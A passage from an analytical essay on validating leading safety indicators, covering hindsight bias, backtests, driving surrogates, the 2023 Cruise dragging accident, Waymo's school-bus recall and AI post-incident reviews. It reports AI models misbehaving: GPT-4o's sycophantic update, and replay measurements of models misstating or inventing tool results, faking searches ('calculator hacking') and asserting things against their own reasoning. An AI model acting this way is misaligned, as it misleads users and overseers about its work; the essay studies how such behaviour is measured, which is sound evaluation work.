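| As-of data | Credit for information that arrived later | Old versions of the data may be lost |
| A forward trial | Any use of known outcomes | It may take many years |

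Legal scholars have proposed hiding the outcome from jurors by splitting a trial into separate parts. Kamin and Rachlinski thought this might be the only complete cure for the bias, but it would be hard to hide from a jury that an accident had happened. Hiding the outcome is easier in a backtest, because the analyst can mix log extracts from before accidents with extracts of the same length from quiet periods, and remove the names and dates. The coders know that accidents followed some of the extracts but not which ones. Each accident extract has to stop well before the accident, since entries from the last hour would reveal the outcome.

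Two coders should mark the same extracts independently. If they often disagree, the definition of a warning is too vague to freeze.

Matched quiet periods correct for the mistake of looking only at failures, which the O-ring temperatures showed can be misleading. But an analyst should not match periods on the indicator being tested. If an analyst testing the maintenance backlog matched them on the number of overdue repairs, the accident and quiet periods would have similar backlogs by design, and a useful indicator would appear worthless.

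Famous accidents are also hard to hold out. An engineer who has read the reports on Davis-Besse will probably think of boric acid when designing a corrosion indicator, even if the formal tuning used only data from other plants. It is better to hold out obscure events that the designers have never studied.

In a forward trial, the operator publishes the indicator's definition, records the readings as they arrive and waits for the outcome. The leading index recently went through a similar test. In December 2022, The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (2022) projected that a recession would start around the end of that year or in early 2023, but none did. In early 2024, the group announced that the index no longer signalled a recession.

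This was a false alarm, and the revised data cannot turn it into a success. One false alarm does not show that the index is useless, since McGuckin and Ozyildirim report that the revised version turned before the economy at every peak and trough from 1959 to the time of their study. However, Yardeni QuickTakes' *Misleading Indicators Still Misleading*, a market commentary, criticizes the Conference Board for also changing its rule of thumb for predicting a recession, from three declines in a row to the number of components falling over six months. The new rule may be better, but it needs its own test on future data, and the 2022 alarm should still count against the old rule.

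People often overlook how quickly a forward trial of a safety indicator can measure false alarms. A company with one serious accident every four years would need 12 years to collect three accidents and get even a rough hit rate. But a company with 100 sites records 1,200 site-months in a year, nearly all of them uneventful, so it can estimate the false alarm rate almost at once. That rate alone will be enough to reject many bad indicators.

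In a live trial, unlike in a backtest, staff may respond to an alarm and prevent the accident, which makes the alarm look false. To allow for this, the operator can decide beforehand which findings would justify an alarm, then record what inspectors find each time. Where a response would be expensive and the danger is not acute, the operator can withhold the readings from the people running the site until the trial ends, but this would be unethical for most serious hazards.

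### Asking a language model to read the logs

Analysts can now give thousands of old log entries to a language model and ask which were warnings. This saves a lot of work, but the model may have learned about the accident in training. The investigation reports on Columbia and Davis-Besse have been public for more than twenty years, and many other documents discuss both events. Researchers who test language models as forecasters have the same problem, because a model's training data may include the outcome it is supposed to predict.

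This leakage raises the hit rate without raising the false alarm rate, because far more people write about accidents than about ordinary months at ordinary plants. For example, a model with no skill might flag 10% of log extracts at random. If an analyst gives it extracts from before ten accidents, and it recognises six from its training data, it flags those six and has a 10% chance of flagging each of the other four. Its expected hit rate is then 64%, with a false alarm rate of 10%, and a reader would reasonably conclude that it can detect danger.

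Telling the model to ignore what happened later is a weak safeguard, and the analyst cannot check whether the instruction worked. Fischhoff's students could not follow the same instruction, though this is an analogy, not evidence about language models. Removing names and dates helps more, but an extract that mentions rust-coloured boric acid and clogged filters on radiation monitors still identifies Davis-Besse.

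The analyst can test for leakage by asking the model which site each extract came from and what happened next. A correct answer is a reason to drop the extract, but a wrong answer does not rule out leakage, because what the model learned in training may affect its ratings even if it cannot name the site.

A better test borrows Fischhoff's design. The analyst makes two copies of the same extract, one naming a plant that had a famous accident and the other naming a plant that had none, and has the model rate each copy separately. Any consistent difference in the ratings must come from the names, since the evidence is identical. Matching ratings rule out an effect of the name, but the model may still recognise the events themselves.

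The cleanest solution is to use only accidents that happened after the model's training data ended, or an older model whose training ended before the accident. However, recent accidents are few, and an older model may be worse at reading logs. Developers may also keep training a model on newer material after its official cut-off date, so the analyst should leave a margin of some months between that date and the accident.

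A model with access to a search engine may find the accident report while looking up background on a valve. Limiting the search to pages published before the accident may not be enough, because someone may have edited an old page since. It is safer to give the model a fixed set of documents saved before the accident.

Leakage also matters when a model proposes the indicators. A model that suggests watching for boric acid on the reactor lid may be repeating the Davis-Besse reports. If so, the suggestion can still be good, but Davis-Besse can't be used to test it.

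### The legitimate use of hindsight

People should still learn from accidents. Roese and Vohs distinguish between using new knowledge to plan and using it to judge the past. A doctor who sees a tumour on a recent X-ray should use it to decide on treatment, but it is a poor basis for blaming another doctor who had only an earlier, less clear X-ray.

The same process can also produce both learning and hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, in which people estimated the values of various objects and then learned some of the true values. Their estimates for new objects improved, but they also remembered their earlier estimates as closer to the truth than they had been.

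An accident is a good place to look for candidate safety indicators. Investigators know which part failed, so they can ask what would have shown its condition, and they are free to propose dozens of measures. They cannot then use the same accident to confirm a measure, because they chose the measure for having changed before that accident. For example, Thiokol came to suspect cold weather because of the 53°F shuttle flight, so only later flights could test that suspicion.

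## Driving data tested against crashes, and the 2023 Cruise accident

Road crashes are common enough that analysts can test an indicator on more than a million of them. AI systems also now drive cars with no human inside. But the main statistical tests have used human drivers, and the worst accident involving the robotaxi company Cruise, in October 2023, included a failure that the company's published safety record did not cover.

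### Near-crashes, time to collision and hard braking

Although crashes are common overall, a single local road may need years to collect enough of them for a reliable estimate. Traffic researchers therefore use surrogate measures, meaning frequent, less severe events that they count in place of crashes. In the 1980s, the US Federal Highway Administration published guidelines for observers who counted conflicts between road users by eye. Researchers now mostly use sensors, which can measure quantities such as

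time to collision = distance between two vehicles / speed at which the gap is closing

A car 60 feet behind another and gaining on it at 20 feet per second has a time to collision of 3 seconds. An analyst can count how often this time falls below a threshold. A near-crash is an event in which someone had to brake or swerve sharply to avoid a crash. Hard braking is the easiest of these three measures to collect because it requires data only on the vehicle's own speed.

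The threshold for hard braking can be low. *The Harsh Truth* (2026), a study of driving in Milan, reports that researchers routinely treat braking above roughly 1.5 to 2 metres per second squared as risky. A car that stops from 20 mph in four and a half seconds slows at about 2 metres per second squared, and many careful drivers brake that hard at red lights.

Researchers validate a surrogate by counting surrogate events and crashes for the same drivers or stretches of road and checking whether the two counts rise together. They have to control for traffic, because long, busy roads have more events of every kind, as large mines did. In one regression described in *The Harsh Truth*, the strongest predictors of harsh braking were a road segment's length and its traffic.

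Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech, and his colleagues proposed that near-crashes must have causes similar to those of crashes, as well as correlate with them, to be used as a safety indicator. Similar causes are harder to check than a correlation because someone has to investigate individual events.

### Near-crashes in the 100-Car study

Guo, Klauer and McGill (2010) examined both conditions in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*. They used the 100-Car study, which recorded everyday driving in cars fitted with sensors and cameras. Factors that often contributed to crashes generally also contributed to near-crashes. But when they combined the two kinds of event to estimate how dangerous a factor was, their estimates were consistently too low.

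For example, suppose that drivers who aren't texting have 1 crash and 10 near-crashes per million miles, while drivers who are texting have 4 crashes and 20 near-crashes. Texting quadruples the crash rate, but the combined count rises only from 11 to 24, a factor of 2.2. Guo and colleagues still considered near-crashes useful when a study has too few crashes. If the combined count always understates the risk, a factor that looks dangerous in the combined data probably is dangerous.

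The match was worse for conflicts with the vehicle ahead. The 2010 study found that these crashes and near-crashes differed significantly in their number of contributing factors, as Seacrist and colleagues (2020) point out. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* later applied two other statistical methods to the 100-Car data, and both showed a severe discrepancy for near-crashes in which a car almost hit the one in front. This matters for hard braking, which is how drivers usually avoid that kind of crash.

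Severity also affects how well near-crashes stand in for crashes. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, a later Virginia Tech study, rated events by hand and supported using near-crashes of high and moderate severity.

### Hard braking on 165,000 road segments

Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of hard braking in *From Lagging to Leading*, using data from cars connected to Android Auto, Google's in-car software. For each road segment, they divided the number of hard-braking events by the miles those cars drove there. They compared this rate with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia, 1.7 million crashes in all. Even so, about 18 times as many segments had hard braking in a month as had a crash.

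They used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. In simplified form, the model is

ln(expected crashes) = ln(traffic × length × years) + a + b × ln(hard-braking rate) + terms for road type, lanes and ramps

The first term controls for exposure, so b describes how the crash *rate* changes with hard braking. If the logarithm of the hard-braking rate is a natural one, as is usual, the published coefficients imply these effects:

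| | Virginia | California |
|---|---|---|
| b (standard error) | 0.23 (0.02) | 0.02 (0.007) |
| Crash rate when hard braking doubles | 17% higher | 1.4% higher |
| Crash rate when the segment has a ramp | 1.7 times as high | 3.5 times as high |

Li and colleagues describe the relationship as strong in both states. It is statistically significant in both, but with 100,000 segments even a very weak relationship can be significant. In California, someone who already knew the road type and whether there was a ramp would learn little from the braking rate.

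Their main example is a California freeway segment between two ramps, which had more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the state's average freeway rate of hard braking. The California coefficient predicts a crash rate only 9% higher for 70 times as much hard braking. They also chose this segment because of its crash rate, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

The true link may be stronger than the measured one. The braking data came from a short recent period, and Google altered them to protect privacy. Both add random error, which usually makes a coefficient smaller.

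A single threshold for all roads would work badly. Drivers braked hard about ten times as often per mile on California's local roads as on its freeways, but crashed only one and a half times as often.

The larger problem is that Li and colleagues collected the hard-braking data in 2025, after most or all of the crashes. They acknowledge that this limits the result to things that change slowly, such as road layout and local driving habits. Arora and Li (2026), in *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, suggest using hard braking as a leading measure, but the study gives no evidence that hard braking rises before crashes do. Testing that would require braking data from one year and crash data from the next.

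A smaller study, *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026), compared hard braking with four and a half years of rear-end crashes at eight junctions with traffic lights. The two were strongly correlated, especially when the braking happened more than 400 feet before the stop line. With only eight junctions, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance. If the researchers tried several distances before choosing 400 feet, the evidence is even weaker.

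### From human drivers to automated ones

All of these results come from human drivers. Some should carry over to automated driving, because a badly designed merge is difficult for any driver. Li and colleagues also cite an estimate that confirming the safety of automated driving from crashes alone would take decades, which creates a strong incentive to use surrogates.

When a person brakes hard, they have usually noticed a danger. An automated car may brake hard for the same reason, or because its latest software is more cautious. A software update can therefore suddenly change the number of hard-braking events without changing the risk of a crash. If the software fails to recognise a danger, the car may not brake at all, so worse perception could lower the count and make the car look safer.

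To validate the measure for automated cars, researchers would need braking and crash records from those cars, separated by software version. Most companies still have too few serious crashes for this, so researchers are left with individual cases.

### The Cruise accident

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, set off from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's, blocked by oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

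The Cruise car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) then filed both reviews with California's utilities commission. According to Exponent, the car's software used an object's last tracked position to determine where an impact had occurred. The software had been losing track of the woman since the Nissan hit her, and it wrongly registered a side impact.

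The software responded to the side impact by directing the car to pull over to the outermost lane, whereas it would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact. The car was already in that lane, but the software did not recognize this because of an error in its map. The car stopped because the trapped woman caused a wheel to slip, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet.

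The two main technical accounts differ on whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the woman. Exponent concluded that it might have been unable to, even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues from Exponent's timeline that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane, when she was 21.5 feet ahead and the car was going 18.4 mph. Stopping in that distance takes a steady deceleration of about 0.53 g if the brakes respond instantly, and somewhat more with a realistic delay. This is hard braking, but well within what a car can do on a dry road.

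### Which of Cruise's measures would have moved?

Neither review set out to assess Cruise's safety practices, so they don't provide a full list of what the company monitored. They and Koopman's paper do mention several records that could have served as indicators:

| Record | Before the accident | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian injuries | none in over five million miles | what the car does after hitting someone |
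| Hardware and software faults | none relevant to the accident | software that works as designed but misreads a situation |
| Stranded cars and interference with emergency crews | numerous incidents | cars that move when they should stay still |

The injury record stayed flat because it did not measure how the software would behave with someone under the car. It was also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, since no injuries in five million miles is compatible with a true rate of up to about one per 1.7 million miles. The relevant exposure for the pullover was the number of times a Cruise car had hit a person, not the number of miles driven. According to the published record, a Cruise car had never injured a person before, so the five million miles gave almost no information about how the pullover would go.

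The next day, engineering and safety staff at Cruise asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against it, given the cars' overall driving and safety records. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". He was probably right that the exact sequence was very unlikely to recur, but the same fault could have occurred after any collision in which the software lost track of a person.

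The count of strandings did change. In August 2023, about six weeks before the accident, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire truck injured a passenger. Koopman thinks the incidents with emergency crews were ample warning that Cruise had removed its human safety drivers too early. Testing his view would require the same counts from other robotaxi companies.

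Cutting the fleet reduced the number of cars at risk but didn't change the pullover behavior. Koopman suggests that criticism of cars blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make them pull over automatically. If so, its efforts to improve one indicator increased a risk it wasn't measuring.

A count of movements after a collision would have been more relevant. Exponent reports that the software's collision response treated anything the car struck as a person, unless it was a motor vehicle or similarly large object. A car that bumped a traffic cone should therefore have followed the same rules as one that hit a pedestrian. Cruise could have counted two kinds of precursor to the dragging: how often its cars moved off after such contacts before a remote operator had looked, and how often the software got the side of the impact wrong.

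Neither review reports a count of post-collision movements. Exponent's report is heavily redacted, so Cruise may have had a count that it never published, but there are no public past readings to compare with the accident. The mistake with the injury record was to use a good number as evidence for the wrong claim. To count post-collision movements, someone at Cruise would have had to think of the danger first and then collect the data. An analyst could still attempt a backtest if the logs of earlier minor contacts survive.

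Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, left out the dragging. The company included it only in its 30-day report, on November 2, when it also recalled 950 vehicles. Anyone using those reports to count post-collision movements in October 2023 would have missed this one. Cruise's staff had first classified the accident as a minor collision and did not raise the classification for nearly two hours.

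### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Two years later, another robotaxi company did have a count of the relevant behaviour. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, cars run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, began driving past such buses after first stopping or slowing down. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, gives most of these dates:

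| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| mid-September | Waymo broadly deploys new driving software |
| September 22 | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then passes it |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in the rate of such events and find a cause |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report |
| October 30 | A Waymo safety committee decides on an urgent software fix |
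| November 5–17 | Waymo updates every affected car |
| December 2 | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. The September software changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes registered that it was in the way and drove on. Police or school districts issued 12 citations for this between September 25 and November 14, and Waymo reported no collisions.

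By Waymo's account, the indicator worked well, rising within weeks of a change to the system. The company decided on a fix 38 days after the first known case. A broader measure would have been less useful. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer also said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. As with Cruise's five million miles, a fleet can have a good injury record and still have a specific fault that could hurt someone.

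### What the school-bus counts can test

The case is weaker as a test of whether bus passings predict accidents, because there was no accident. Treating the recall as the outcome would be circular, since Waymo recalled the software because of the passings.

It would also be a mistake to credit the indicator with predicting a collision that happened soon afterwards. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) reports that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and does not mention a school bus in its summary. An analyst who had defined the outcome beforehand as a collision at a stopped bus would exclude this one.

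The records also contain little information about how dangerous each passing was. By late November 2025, Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, had cited 19 documented incidents in Austin, Texas. Even if none of the 19 passings led to a collision, the true chance of one per passing could still be as high as 15%.

There is also no good denominator for the citations. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the investigation, puts Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, the 12 citations work out to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. Passings per encounter with a stopped bus would be a more useful figure and would also allow a comparison with human drivers.

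Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, in Austin on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. Four passenger vehicles passed the bus. The Waymo car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", so the car passed the bus too, and another vehicle followed it.

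This happened about two months after Waymo finished installing the fix, which addressed how the software weighed getting out of the way against waiting. The remote assistant's error was a different fault. A count of passings includes both faults, so it is a good check on whether the cars obey the law but a poor guide to why they break it.

It is also unclear when the problem began. Waymo says in the recall report that the behaviour appeared only with the new software, but Atlanta's schools told Education Week (2026) that they had recorded nine Waymo violations since May 2025, months before the update. If any of the nine happened before mid-September, either the passings had more than one cause or the fault was older than Waymo thought. Weekly counts from before the update would help settle this and show how unusual the October rise was.

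On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had completed the fix. The article lists 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but Austin had already documented 19 by late November 2025, and Atlanta's schools had counted nine by January 2026. The article's totals are evidently out of date or counted inconsistently, so an analyst could not use them to compare the rates before and after the fix.

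St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the eight months include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Citations also miss some cases, including the first on Waymo's own list, which the company found through its monitoring.

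## Post-incident reviews of language models

Waymo could count illegal bus passings because traffic law defines them. Companies that run language models often have no definition of a failure until one happens in public. Some then publish a post-incident review, and the better reviews describe what the company was measuring beforehand and the results.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its system prompt that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

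The company's first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on April 29. It blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised fixes, but gave no readings from before the launch. The second account, on May 2, did:

| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | "generally looked good" |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | users seemed to like it |
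| Hands-on testing by staff | some testers felt the model was slightly off |
| Launch test for sycophancy | did not exist |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not made it part of the launch checks. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Managers weighed good metrics against a few testers' unease and decided to launch.

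The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because one of its measures was the same kind of user rating, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, that the update had added as a training signal. A model trained on such ratings will tend to score well on them, whether or not its answers are good. The NRC's 1999 test of its reactor indicators was circular in a similar way.

In hindsight, the testers' doubts look like the best indicator, but the review doesn't show how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If the update under review was one of the five and the only one testers doubted, they would still have had a one-in-five chance of picking it by luck. Doubts about all five would not have helped distinguish the faulty update from the others.

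OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. That seems sensible, because delaying an update usually does little harm. No one knows how many good updates this policy would delay.

Unlike refinery analysts, a developer that has kept its old language models can write a sycophancy test today and run it on every past version to get scores that nobody recorded at the time. OpenAI promised to add such a test to its launch process, but neither statement reports scores for earlier versions.

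### Anthropic's server faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. On September 9, *Model output quality* (2025), a log on Anthropic's status page, described two faults. The first degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's responses from August 5 to September 4, with a larger effect from August 29. The second affected some responses from Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. On September 12, Anthropic added Claude Opus 3 to the models affected by the second fault.

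A technical postmortem of September 17 identified three faults. The first sent requests to servers set up for a different kind of job. The second put stray characters into answers, such as Thai or Chinese in a reply to an English question. The third was an error in how the software picked the next word. An analyst who scored the incident from the September 9 log would have had the wrong number of faults and an incomplete list of affected models.

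The postmortem also reports that the routing fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. If misrouted answers scored 20 points lower on some measure of quality, the average over all requests would have fallen by 0.16 points in early August, too little to notice, and by 3.2 points in the worst hour. The score on a test that happened to run only on correctly configured servers would not have changed.

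Anthropic gave two other reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the evaluations missed the decline that users described. The company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

Users' complaints were the first indicator to move, rising sharply on August 29, 24 days after the routing fault began. A routine change that day in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers had made the fault worse, but engineers did not immediately connect it to the complaints. Complaints seem to have been a poor detector while the fault affected fewer than 1 request in 100, but a good one once it was widespread.

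### Anthropic's review of April 2026

Seven months later Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes and reports what the tests had shown for each:

| Change | In force | Tests beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waits | March 4 to April 7 | slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits |
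| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | all passed |
| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to 20 | no decline over several weeks |

The reading did drop before the first of these, but Anthropic judged that the gain in speed justified it. Users disagreed. The failure was less in measuring the drop than in judging how large a drop was acceptable, and the review mentions no threshold for that.

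The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. A test suite cannot detect such a bug unless at least one test leaves a session idle for that long, however many tests it includes.

The short-answer instruction is the most useful case for a backtest. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. That evaluation was available and could have given warning, but nobody had run it on this change before the complaints.

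A 3% drop would have stood out beforehand only if it was large compared with the noise. If engineers compare two separate sets of 500 tasks, each with a pass rate of about 70%, chance alone produces a gap of at least 3 percentage points about 30% of the time. Using the same tasks for both runs reduces this noise, and the drop in both models makes chance a less likely explanation. However, this evaluation was one of a wider set, and with enough evaluations, at least one will usually fall by chance.

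Anthropic began looking into users' reports in early March but at first found them hard to tell from the normal variation in feedback. Without knowing that normal variation, an outsider can't judge whether complaints had crossed any reasonable threshold in March, or whether similar bursts had occurred in months when the software was fine. Some users were sure there was a problem. Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and that other users felt Anthropic had dismissed their complaints.

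Complaints also come late, because people complain about answers they have already received. That delay is tolerable when the harm is a day of bad code, but it would be much less so if the first bad answer could do serious damage. Of the signals in these reviews, only the doubts of OpenAI's testers and the small drop that Anthropic accepted came before release.

Anthropic also ran its own small backtest, giving the faulty code changes to its automated code reviewer. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the idle-session bug when running on Opus 4.7 but missed it when running on Opus 4.6. This is a good reason to use the newer model, but the test didn't measure the false alarm rate. To measure it, Anthropic could run the same tool on a few hundred harmless changes from the same weeks and publish how many it flagged.

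### An account below the threshold for police

In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, writes in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. They found a violation of the usage policy but no "credible and imminent planning", and for that reason OpenAI did not contact the police. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes OpenAI's standard for telling the police as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

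The account had therefore crossed the thresholds for review and for a ban, but not the third. A requirement of imminence tends to exclude early warnings. If the attacker had no concrete plan in June 2025, the reviewers could have applied the rule correctly and still passed over a real warning. The ban also meant that OpenAI could no longer monitor the attacker through that account. The attacker had a second account, which the company discovered only after the police released the attacker's name.

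*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian* (Bond, 2026) reports on suits alleging that staff recommended alerting the police and that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled them. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, managers ignored a warning, and a lower threshold for raising warnings would not necessarily have helped.

O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the account under its present criteria, which no longer require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. The company had revised the criteria some months before the letter, apparently before the shooting. That makes the case a better test of them than if OpenAI had revised them in response to it. But the people who judged that the account would now qualify already knew what its owner had done. OpenAI has promised further changes based on Tumbler Ridge, and testing those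 will require other cases.

The letter gives no figure for how many other accounts the lower threshold would have sent to the police, so nobody can calculate the false alarm rate. Precision could be very low. In an invented example, reviewers ban 5,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of the owners later attack someone. Referring every banned account would give the police five real warnings and 4,995 false ones, a precision of 0.1%.

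Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports the only public count, which covers July to September 2026, after OpenAI changed its referral criteria. That rate would be about 800 referrals a year. OpenAI did not publish a figure for any earlier quarter, so this could be a large or small increase on the old criteria. It also did not publish how many accounts it had reviewed or how many referrals led to charges.

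The referrals would be hard to score even if their outcomes were known. OpenAI cites the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. He was released after 54 days in custody, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. The absence of a murder would not show whether the referral prevented one or had a man detained over a false alarm. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to any particular metrics.

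### Replaying past conversations

A direct way to test pre-release measurements is to compare them with what the model does after release. In December 2025, three OpenAI researchers described evaluations based on real user traffic. A larger group then tested the idea on several models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports the results.

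The researchers take conversations that users had with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims to have finished a task. The share of bad replies is the forecast of the rate after release. Once the new model is released, the researchers grade real conversations with it in the same way and compare the two rates.

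The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are backtests. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the outcome. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from excellent to badly wrong. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
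|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting information as true against its own reasoning | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first row is impressive because the method correctly predicted that the rate would triple. The last row has the worst error. Calculator hacking, in which the model does sums with its web browser while behaving as if it had run a search, was 21 times as common as forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service, which engineers can probably fix.

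The fourth row, emotional dependence, is the most relevant to GPT-4o's sycophancy because it is among the closest of the 20 categories to what went wrong in April 2025. The forecast was slightly below the old rate, but the actual rate rose two and a half times. For a related category, reinforcing users' delusional or paranoid beliefs, the forecast was also below the old rate and the actual rate was above it. Replay covers one reply at a time, and these harms may build up over many, though in preliminary work the researchers found no meaningful gain from simulating longer exchanges.

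### How well replay compares with simpler methods

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Judging that figure requires knowing how well other methods would have done.

OpenAI's existing evaluations, an alternative to replay, use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare after a release. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases and the existing evaluations in 7. But nobody can know before a release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 cases, replay predicted the direction correctly in 20 and the existing evaluations in 16.

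Replay was right and the evaluations were wrong on five of the 13 large changes, and the reverse never happened. Three of the five concerned extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on that evaluation, so it showed no change, but the rate in real use rose about eighteenfold with GPT-5.1, fell by more than half with GPT-5.2 and then rose more than fivefold with GPT-5.4. The rates were tiny, at most 4.6 per 100,000 replies. The evaluation could not distinguish between these models, though it might still detect a much worse one.

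The other alternative was to assume that rates of misbehavior would not change from one model to the next. This was the researchers' main comparison for GPT-5.4. Replay had lower error than this no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). The no-change forecast was hard to improve on because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. Replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

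The paper discloses more than most about how its forecasts changed. The team registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, the team improved the software and registered a second set on April 20, a day before any of its members looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected two errors in the figures for the simpler methods. One was a typo that gave a rate as 74 instead of 267.7, which made replay look better.

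| Forecasts | Replay against existing evaluations | Replay against no change |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | p = 0.13 | p = 0.64 |
| April 20, after release but before seeing outcomes | p = 0.006 | p = 0.20 |
| Corrected, after seeing outcomes | p = 0.047 | p = 0.66 |

The forecasts made before the release did not clearly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues decline to call the corrected advantage over the evaluations confirmatory, although it is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In its summary, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered and does not mention the revision.

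### What replay can and cannot measure

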